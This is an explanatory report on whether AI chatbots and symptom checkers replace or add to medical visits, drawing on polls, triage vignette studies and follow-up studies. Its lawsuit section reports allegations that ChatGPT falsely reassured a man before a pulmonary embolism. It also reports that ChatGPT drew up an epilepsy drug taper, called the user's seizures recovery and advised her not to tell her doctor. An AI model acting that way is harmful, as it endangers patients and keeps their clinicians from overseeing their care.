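In the British survey, nearly a quarter of the people who had used AI instead of arranging an appointment gave long NHS waiting times as a reason. In Gallup's survey, 21% of recent users said they turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Some of these people may mention a symptom to a chatbot before they tell anyone else. If the chatbot's advice then leads them to see a doctor, it adds a visit.

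### Usage records and diaries

OpenAI can see when and roughly where people ask health questions, without relying on their memories. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* reported, from the company's January 2026 report, that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours. Most waking hours also fall outside clinic hours. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and 72 of those, or 64%, fall outside nine to five on weekdays. If people asked health questions evenly through their waking hours, nearly two-thirds of the conversations would still take place when clinics are closed. Only the difference between 64% and about 70% therefore suggests that people use ChatGPT more when they cannot reach a doctor, and some of that difference may come from people being at work during the day.

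OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes from a hospital, averaged over four weeks in late 2025. For comparison, Americans sent ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including bills and claims. Advice at home should be most useful in remote places, because long journeys add time and expense to a visit. But one worried person can send a dozen messages in an evening, and without the number of users in these places, the figures can't show whether people there ask more than city dwellers do. The records also don't show whether users went to the hospital after the conversation.

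Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, had 25 patients with various conditions keep a diary for four weeks about how they used chatbots and what they thought of them, and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to weigh decisions about their care, prepare to talk to clinicians, understand medical language, and get emotional support. One patient with a perforated eardrum used a chatbot at several points, starting in the early stages of care.

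The study describes well how conversational AI can complement care, but it can't show how often AI replaces it. The participants were already patients, so people who had stayed away from doctors had little chance of being included. Cao and colleagues also told everyone at the start that the tools supplement professional care and do not replace it. That was a sensible safety measure, but it discouraged people from replacing care with AI, which is what a study of substitution would need to observe.

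### Why a reported skipped visit is weak evidence

People who report skipping a visit because of AI know that they did not go, but they can only guess whether they would have gone without the chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT tells Wilson that her sore throat can wait, and she goes to work. She had not yet decided whether to see a doctor, so she could truthfully answer either yes or no to Gallup's question. The advice may also change how people remember their earlier intentions. A month after a chatbot reassured them, they may believe they were never very worried.

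A 30-day limit can also make it look as if a chatbot prevented a visit that it only delayed, since the patient may see a doctor in the fifth week. A delay can be harmless or fatal, depending on the illness, but the health service must still provide the appointment. Asking about a whole year, as KFF did, catches more of the late visits but requires people to remember further back.

None of these pollsters had a clinician judge whether the visit was needed, so Gallup's 14% doesn't separate reflux patients who rightly stayed at home from heart attack patients who should have gone. In Gallup's survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These are users' own judgments, and a patient who could reliably tell which tests were unnecessary would have had less reason to ask AI. The surveys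 also miss anyone who stayed at home and died.

Gallup also didn't publish the share of users who saw a doctor because of AI, which could offset the 14% who skipped a visit. The nearest figure is the 22% of recent users who said AI had helped them identify issues earlier. If about two-thirds of them then saw a doctor they would not otherwise have seen, the visits prompted would have matched the visits skipped. Nobody knows the true share, so readers can't conclude from the 14% alone that AI reduces visits.

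One poll asked about both directions. In May 2026 eHealth, a company that sells health insurance, found that 37% of people who used AI for health said its advice had led them not to get care, while 30% said it had led them to get care. For 27% it changed nothing, and 6% changed something about care they were already receiving. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026), which reports these figures, gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. Each person gave a single answer, although someone who consults a chatbot every week may have stayed at home once and gone to the doctor another time. The seven-point difference is therefore too weak to show that AI lowers demand. The poll does suggest that many people will report visits prompted by AI if pollsters ask about them.

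EMARKETER suggests that the 37% may reflect false reassurance, but the figure would be the same if all of those people only had colds. The article also mentions a report by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, on people who sought a second opinion after an appointment. About half the time, this led to another visit to a doctor. If that is right, some of the 56% who do research after seeing a doctor are adding to demand.

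### Two lawsuits

Unlike pollsters, lawyers who sue over a chatbot's advice have a transcript of the conversation. Two suits filed against OpenAI in 2026 concern people who, according to their lawyers, went without medical help they needed. The details that follow are allegations.

Quartz (2026) reported that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in a San Francisco court in July. The details come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). Winters had been ill since 2022 and had seen several doctors, who largely dismissed his symptoms. He began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024. That October, he asked about a numb thigh, and ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. By the summer of 2025 he was having dizzy spells and unstable blood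 pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner, and that his condition would count as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes.

A couple of weeks later, he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin and asked whether he should go to hospital. It allegedly described the tenderness as "not something dangerous". Within hours he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs, and he nearly died. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it. Winters is therefore alleging two kinds of harm. One is diversion from care, because ChatGPT kept him from a hospital he was thinking of going to. The other is that its advice to keep still helped to cause the emergency.

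The second suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman from Seattle who had taken lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, for several years. Her parents sued in California in October. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), Wan had learned that she was losing her job, and she feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. Her parents allege that it drew up a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. When she had seizures, it allegedly told her they were part of recovery, and at one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

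Wan died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication, so the finding does not settle whether the taper contributed. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that it did. WPXI cites a New York Times report on the chat logs, in which Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

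In May, the family of a student who died of an overdose brought a different suit against OpenAI. The company responded that the version of ChatGPT involved was no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The first point matters when using these cases to judge current products. Winters used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The second describes how the company wants people to use ChatGPT, and both suits are about people who allegedly used it differently.

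### What a single case can prove

If the allegations are true, each case shows that AI health advice can harm people by diverting them from care. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that users always treat the advice as a supplement. The transcripts can also show what a person was considering before the chatbot answered, whereas polls rely on people's memories. Winters was asking whether to go to hospital, and members of his family were urging him to seek care, which makes it more believable that he would otherwise have gone. The court would still have to decide what would have happened if he had. By his own account, doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, and they might have done so again.

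Like Wan, Heedeok Han's patient with low sodium stopped a medicine on ChatGPT's advice, but the patient recovered. A pollster would have counted Han's patient as someone who skipped a contact with a doctor, but would never have reached Wan. Lawsuits include cases like Wan's but omit people who recovered, as Han's patient did, and people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time, because they have no reason to sue.

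For this reason the cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of its roughly 300 million weekly health users, that would be 300 people a week, or about 15,600 a year, and most of their families might never look at the chat logs. If it harmed one in a hundred million, it would be three people a week. A handful of lawsuits could result from either rate. With so many users, some will also fall gravely ill soon after asking about their health, whatever the chatbot tells them, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish those cases from the ones it caused.

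## Tests on written cases: which way the advice errs

Researchers estimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice by using vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. Doctors first agree on the right level of care for each vignette. Researchers then give the vignettes to a tool, or to lay people using the tool, and compare the answers with the doctors' judgment. They can count under-triage (advising too little care) and over-triage (advising too much) separately to see which way the advice errs. Most of the tools tested send many people with minor complaints to a doctor. It is harder to determine how often the tools miss emergencies.

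### Symptom checkers before chatbots

The method became standard after Semigran and colleagues published *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* in 2015. According to Kopka and Feufel's *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026), the team took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 15 could be treated at home. Two physicians settled the right answers, and a researcher typed the cases into 23 symptom checkers.

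The symptom checkers gave the correct diagnosis in 34% of evaluations and recommended the right level of care in 57%. They recommended the right level in 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-urgent cases and 33% of the self-care cases. No level of care is lower than self-care, so every wrong recommendation in the self-care cases was too cautious.

The overall figure of 57% depends on the even split between the three groups. Kopka and Feufel criticise sets of written cases for not matching the mix of problems that real users have. If 2% of users had emergencies, 18% had non-urgent problems and 80% could treat themselves, the same symptom checkers would have been right 38% of the time.

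*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found that the tools were generally more cautious than health professionals. One Dutch system advised a visit to the doctor in 85% of cases, even when the symptoms were suitable for self-care. But the tools varied widely, and some of their advice was not cautious enough. When three symptom checkers assessed patients with abdominal pain, 39% of their assessments were more urgent than the physician's and 30% were less urgent. In an NHS pilot of four systems, agreement with clinical experts ranged from 30% to 95%. The best results came from the company Babylon, which tested its own app on written cases and reported 88% accuracy, compared with 76% for doctors.

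### ChatGPT Health on sixty vignettes

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in January, within a week of its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Each of the 960 responses ended in a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

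Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the results for those were:

| Right level of care | Responses | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health got 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies right. These figures are easy to misread as failure rates because the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduced, gives them after mentioning "failures" at the two extremes. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported the 35% correctly, and Digital Health Insights (2026) reported that the product sent the other roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

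ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 95% of the home-care cases when it lacked test results and other clinical findings, compared with 34% when it had them. People asking about symptoms at home rarely have laboratory results, so the higher figure is closer to their situation. But it comes from only four scenarios. In one of them, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, which is hard to call a serious error.

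The evidence on emergencies is even thinner, because the 51.6% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health's explanations of the asthma case identified a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but treated the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In all 33 misses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

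After the first round of peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. One reviewer concluded, in the paper's peer review file, that it handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. Pooling these with the original emergencies gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%, but a different choice of emergencies would change that figure. The results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies with classic signs and can miss those that are still developing. The same reviewer noted that the 16 variants made little difference to most answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 independent tests.

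The variation that did matter was a line saying that friends or family had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of care were acceptable, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. People who hope to stay at home may well include such a detail in their question. The researchers also tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, and it appeared no more reliably in the more serious cases.

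### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but independent researchers have also objected that the study did not reflect typical use. The study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, rely only on the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

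In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of those rules. In the first version, from March, they argued that the format rather than the model caused the failures. Their most striking evidence was an asthma case that they gave to each of five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 letter responses and all 25 free ones. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

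They have since narrowed that claim, because a second experiment gave the opposite result. They ran the base version of each of the original 60 vignettes through six models. With the original prompt, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health in the original data. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with that prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single-letter reply to the same rewritten messages.

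The free-text answers scored as misses all advised the patient to be seen the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The four-letter scale has no option for that advice, so the scorers recorded it as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a small sample thought such answers were appropriate, and also disagreed with the original judgment that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

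Whether conditional advice is safe depends on how the patient follows it. A patient who checks their blood sugar and goes straight to hospital when it is high loses a few minutes, but one who remembers only "see a doctor today" may wait until morning if the surgery is closed.

### More cases and newer models

In August, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) addressed some of these problems in *CARE-BENCH*. They let 11 models answer in their own words, revealed each patient's story in up to three stages, and counted asking for more information as a possible right answer. They ran the test twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The table gives three of the models' error rates, first without the instruction and then with it.

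| Error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed care not recommended | 23.3% / 5.5% | 28.8% / 4.8% | 78.8% / 63.7% |
| Care recommended too readily | 43.1% / 56.9% | 34.1% / 48.0% | 6.5% / 14.6% |
| Urgent care not recommended | 15.7% / 9.8% | 19.6% / 13.7% | 45.1% / 37.3% |
| Urgent care recommended wrongly | 18.3% / 16.5% | 10.1% / 8.3% | 2.8% / 6.0% |

One short instruction made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to miss people who needed care, but more likely to send people to a doctor unnecessarily. Developers write such instructions for their own products, so they can partly choose which way the advice errs. Gemini Pro erred in the other direction with or without the instruction. A health system could therefore get more or fewer visits depending on which chatbot its patients use.

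The second row overstates the number of unneeded visits because it includes cases in which the model should have asked a question first, and some of those patients would have turned out to need a doctor. Across all 11 models, the models asked for more information in only 19% of the answers where they should have, or 33.5% with the instruction. Hua and colleagues also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut off the recommendation in some longer ones. They used GPT-5.5 both to help write the cases and to classify the answers.

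Real patients may also write less calmly than the people who compose vignettes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or changed the patient's gender, and compared five older models with ten physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewording often widened the gap. GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of the original cases and the physicians in 90.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the language became more colourful.

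Some rewrites may have changed the medical content by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after rewriting. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, and the worst model lost 14. The physicians had an advantage in all these comparisons because their majority vote defined the right answer.

### What happens when lay people use the chatbot

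In all of these newer tests, researchers wrote the messages and scored the chatbot's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead scored the decisions of people who had used a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. For each one, they agreed on the best of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each set of symptoms might suggest.

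Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

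When given the scenarios directly, the three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices about care were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

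Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked both of them how the headache began.

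The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so better communication would not have prevented every error.

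Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, whereas most chatbots overestimate urgency when tested alone. If people discount a cautious chatbot's advice, its caution will produce fewer extra visits than those tests suggest. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 users rated their cases as slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, using a chatbot instead of a search engine barely changed what people decided to do.

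Those models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but think it unclear whether their users will do any better. Ramaswamy, Fraile Navarro and Hua all tested newer models, but without lay users, so their results can't show whether users do better. Higher test scores are weak evidence that they will, because the 2024 models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of their users handled correctly. Chatbots playing the patient were also a poor substitute for real participants. They chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

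Anyone repeating the experiment today would also have trouble finding a control group that does not use AI. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when they collected their data.

### From wrong advice to visits

In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) ran 50 vignettes through symptom checkers to assess how the tools might affect the use of health services. Such estimates are difficult because they need facts about the users as well as the tools.

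Suppose an imaginary chatbot has 1,000 users. Twenty have an emergency, 180 need a routine appointment, and 800 have minor complaints that need no visit. The chatbot wrongly tells 20% of the first two groups that they can stay at home, and wrongly tells 40% of the third group to seek care. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar error rates without the added instruction. When the advice conflicts with users' plans, half follow the advice and half keep to their plans.

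Suppose all 20 people with an emergency were about to go to hospital, 120 of the 180 were going to see a doctor, and so were 200 of the 800.

| Users | Number | Planned a visit | Visits stopped | Visits prompted | Visits after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Routine appointment needed | 180 | 120 | 12 | 24 | 132 |
| Minor complaint | 800 | 200 | 60 | 120 | 260 |
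| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 74 | 144 | 410 |

In the bottom group, the chatbot correctly tells 120 of the 200 people who planned a visit that they don't need one, and 60 of them stay at home. It also wrongly tells 240 of the other 600 to see a doctor, and 120 of them go, so the group makes 60 extra visits. Total visits rise by 70, or 21%, while two people with an emergency stay at home who would otherwise have gone to hospital. If both were heart attacks, the two missed visits would cost £99,200 at the invented values used earlier (£49,600 for a needed visit and £400 for an unneeded one). That is about four times the cost of the 60 extra visits for minor complaints.

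The result for each group follows from a short formula:

Change in visits = users × share who follow the advice × (share the chatbot sends to care − share who already planned to go)

For minor complaints, the change is 800 × 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 60 more visits. For emergencies, it is 20 × 0.5 × (0.80 − 1.00) = −2, or two fewer visits. The chatbot adds visits in any group where it recommends care more often than people already planned to seek it. An over-triage rate of 40% therefore increases unneeded visits only if fewer than 40% of people with minor complaints already planned to see a doctor.

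Both results could reverse if people had different plans, even though the chatbot and its score on a vignette test stayed the same. Suppose only 10 of the 20 people with an emergency had planned to go to hospital, and 400 of the 800 with minor complaints had planned to see a doctor. The chatbot now keeps one person with an emergency at home but sends four others to hospital. Visits for minor complaints fall by 40, and total visits fall by 25.

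The formula also assumes that people are as willing to follow advice to seek care as advice to stay home, which may be wrong. In the NHS pilot that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, people the tools advised to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department often said they would try a GP first. Suppose half of the people in the first example follow reassurance but only a quarter follow advice to seek care. The number of visits the chatbot prompts for minor complaints would then fall from 120 to 60, the same as the number it stops.

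Even the error rates are less certain than they look. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, note that patients may describe their symptoms less reliably than researchers who copy symptoms from a vignette, and that a case may have more than one right answer. Even exact error rates would supply only one of the three numbers missing from the formula. The other two have to come from people who are actually ill or worried, because the participants in Bean's experiment had no symptoms and no plans for dealing with them.

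## Following users from intention to action

Just before people with real symptoms use a tool, researchers can ask them what they plan to do. They ask again after the person has read the advice, and later check what the person did. A difference between the two answers suggests that the advice changed someone's mind. Comparing the first plan with what the person did comes closer to counting diversions and new utilisation, provided that people would otherwise have followed their plans. Most studies of this kind have followed users of symptom checkers rather than conversational AI.

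### Studies that stop at the plan

The largest early study, *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019), measured only what users planned to do. It covered 158,083 uses of Buoy, a free symptom checker, between March and December 2018. Before using Buoy, 47% of users planned to see a primary care doctor and 34% did not know what to do. Afterwards, the share who did not know fell to 21%. Among those who named a level of care both times, 32% switched to a less urgent one and 4% to a more urgent one.

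This is weaker evidence that symptom checkers reduce demand than it looks, because only the second question let users choose self-treatment or "watch and wait". Someone who had always meant to stay at home may have picked primary care in the first question as the nearest option, and would then have counted as moving to less urgent care. The study also could not record people who planned to stay at home and then decided to see a doctor, the most obvious kind of new utilisation. Winn and colleagues had both answers for only 12% of the uses in that period.

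*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, a smaller British study of another symptom checker, Ada, found a similar pattern, with 12.8% of participants saying they would now seek less urgent care and 1.2% saying they would seek more urgent care. But the participants were patients at a primary care practice who had already decided to see a doctor, so they had more room to lower the urgency of their plans than to raise it.

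### The ESSENCE study in Portugal

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) also tracked what people did. The study, called ESSENCE, followed adults who used Ada inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Users said what they planned to do, answered Ada's questions, read a report on likely conditions and recommended care, and then stated their plans again. The app showed them services they could book only after this second answer. The researchers searched CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to everyone who had none. Three senior CUF doctors, who did not know the patients' plans or Ada's advice, later judged what level of care each visit had required.

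The study enrolled 1,470 people. Of the 1,338 who answered both questions about their plans, 33% changed their answer straight after the assessment. The researchers found out what 721 people later did, 717 of whom had answered the first question.

| | Plan before advice (1,338 people) | Plan after advice (same people) | Plan before advice (717 people) | What they did (same people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
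| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

Of the 717 people, 28.9% ended up with less urgent care than they had first planned, and 17.2% with more urgent care. Among 382 people who made non-emergency visits, the doctors judged the original plan appropriate for 29.8% and the care actually sought appropriate for 64.4%. Much of that gain probably came from people who had planned to see a specialist but saw a primary care doctor instead.

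Ada Health (2026), which makes the tool, announced that Ada had "more than doubled the proportion receiving clinically appropriate care". But the 29.8% is a share of plans, and nobody knows how many of those patients would have received appropriate care without Ada.

### The advice and the booking button

Most of the improvement came after people had read the advice and stated their new plans. When they stated those plans, the share that was appropriate had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Slightly more people had changed their plans to more urgent care (9.4%) than to less urgent care (8.2%). More people planned to see a specialist than before, even though Ada's overall recommendation was primary care for about three-quarters of participants.

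The app then offered them bookings, including video consultations and same-day primary care appointments. Specialist visits fell by 20 percentage points. Cotte and colleagues think these options strongly influenced behaviour, but they had no data on which links people clicked, so they could not separate the effect of the booking options from that of the advice. They argue that the advice mattered because people whose plans were appropriate after reading it had 2.84 times the odds of getting appropriate care. That may only mean that people with sensible plans tend to carry them out. Whether Ada's own advice was appropriate did not predict whether people got appropriate care.

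If the bookings caused most of the effect, ESSENCE is better evidence about Amazon's assistant, which can also book appointments, than about a chatbot that only answers questions. It also matters that CUF offered the bookings, because it sells care and still earns money when a patient swaps a specialist for a video consultation. Six of the study's eleven authors listed Ada Health as their affiliation and four listed CUF, although a CUF team audited the statistics independently of Ada.

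### Emergency visits went up

Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. But 93 people who had not planned to go went, so 152 people went in total, compared with the 96 who had planned to. Ada Health's product page, *Care utilization*, advertises the 37 as "38.5%" of those who planned an emergency visit but omits the 93. Cotte and colleagues also write of "reduced specialist and emergency visits" in their discussion, which contradicts their own table.

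The doctors could rate the decision for only 29 of the 37, and they thought 27 had been right to avoid the emergency department. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, so it did not falsely reassure either of them. In its announcement, Ada Health wrote that nearly 40% of those who had planned an emergency visit chose a less urgent setting that the doctors rated as appropriate, but the 27 confirmed cases are 28% of the 96.

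The rise in emergency visits may have been a good thing. The doctors rated 132 of them and found 95 appropriate, including 54 by people who had not originally planned to go. If Ada prompted those 54 visits, they belong to the best outcome in the table, needed visits that the advice prompted. But Ada had recommended emergency care before only 39 of the 132. Many of the other patients may have got worse, or fallen ill while CUF's in-person primary care was closed, as it is from Saturday afternoon until Monday.

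Few people seem to have come to harm by choosing less urgent care. Of the 207 who chose it, five later needed emergency care, for problems such as complications of tonsillitis and worsening jaundice. However, CUF's records don't show admissions to public hospitals, where many patients go because private hospitals in Portugal ask for a large deposit before admission.

### The people who disappeared

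Whether Ada replaced care or added to it depends mainly on how many people stayed at home, and the study found almost no change in that number. Of the 55 people who had planned to manage at home or see a pharmacist, 46 sought other care. Another 40, who had planned something else or were unsure, ended up managing at home or seeing a pharmacist. On these figures, Ada prompted about as many visits as it prevented.

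But the researchers don't know what happened to 749 people, more than half of those enrolled. These people had no recorded visit to CUF in those two weeks and didn't answer the email, so they either found care elsewhere or went without. Visits to CUF appeared in the records automatically, whereas people who stayed at home were counted only if they replied.

The email survey allows a rough guess about the 749 participants whose behaviour is unknown. It was the only source for 192 others, of whom 50 (26%) had managed at home. If the missing 749 behaved the same way, another 195 stayed at home, for a total of 245 of the 1,470, or 17%. That is more than double the 7% who had planned to, and the study would then look like evidence that Ada replaces visits. The guess could easily be wrong, because people who saw a doctor elsewhere may have been more or less willing to reply. The share who stayed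 at home could be anywhere from 3%, if all 749 found care, to 54%, if none did.

People who wanted to stay at home were also less likely to enter the study. More than 16,000 people completed the assessment, but to enrol they had to answer the second question and share their report with a CUF doctor. Someone who had just received a reassuring result from Ada had little reason to do that. After the assessment, the proportion planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9% in the wider group of users but hardly changed among participants.

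### How well a plan predicts behaviour

ESSENCE had no control group, so its results depend on the assumption that people would have carried out their first plan if they had never seen Ada. The study's data make this hard to believe. Only 45.4% of participants followed the plan they stated after reading the advice, barely more than the 41.0% who did what they had planned before reading it. Participants had already read the advice when they made the second plan, so more than half of them departed from it for some other reason. The booking options were probably one reason. Symptoms also fade or get worse within two weeks, and the specialist may have had no appointments.

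Many people would therefore have changed course without Ada. Suppose that people who use no tool keep to their plans 45% of the time. Then 55% would change anyway, and Ada could account for only about four points of the 59% who did something other than what they first planned. Nobody measured the true figure for CUF's patients, which would have required withholding the tool from some of them at random. This weakness is more serious in the Buoy study, where the second plan was the final measurement.

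### Do people follow advice to seek care, or advice to stay at home?

The formula for changes in visits depends on how often people follow advice that differs from their plans, and whether they follow advice to seek more care as often as advice to seek less. *Using AI-based virtual triage to improve acuity-level alignment of patient care seeking* (Gellert, Garber and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people are much more willing to increase the care they planned to seek than to reduce it. The study examined 8,088 uses of a symptom checker by patients of Reliant Medical Group in Massachusetts. Infermedica makes the tool, and Reliant had linked it to its nurse triage service.

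Fewer patients had a face-to-face or video appointment than had planned one (34.7% against 47.2%), and fewer looked after themselves than had planned to (26.7% against 34.8%). More had a telephone call or written consultation than had planned one (36.3% against 17.2%), and more made an emergency visit (2.4% against 0.7%). In total, 73% of patients had some contact with a clinician, while 65% had planned to. The tool therefore appears to have replaced appointments and added to demand for quicker forms of care, which might still save the practice time. The triage nurses spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each case.

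When the tool advised more urgent care than patients had planned, 95% reportedly followed the advice, compared with 54% when it advised less urgent care. The 95% figure is doubtful because Gellert and colleagues count 2,645 cases in which patients did not follow advice that differed from their plan, but only 940 of those appear in the tables behind the two percentages. If the other 1,705 patients had all been told to seek more urgent care, the 95% would fall to about 50%. The researchers also didn't check whether nurses had contacted patients and changed the advice. Like ESSENCE, the study had no control group, and most of its authors were affiliated with the tool's maker.

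Other studies found that many people did not follow urgent advice. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* reports that 14 of the 26 people told to go to an emergency department went. *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting in east midlands* reports that 16 of 40 English patients followed advice to seek urgent or emergency care, compared with 43 of 67 who were given advice about a non-urgent or already booked GP appointment. Chambers and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which 20 of 35 people said they had followed an online system's advice, but the researchers had originally questioned 192 people.

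People may take urgent advice more seriously when it comes from a person. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* reports feedback from 606 users of a telephone service for sick children. Of those advised to go to a children's emergency department, 84% did. Adults using a website for themselves may be less cautious than parents, but *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports that users of NHS 111's website also follow its advice less often than callers do.

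The most recent of these studies, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), compared two versions of Infermedica's public symptom checker. One used a fixed-choice questionnaire, and the other used a language model to handle the conversation. The same medical software chose the advice in both. Users picked the version they preferred and could then answer a survey about what they intended to do.

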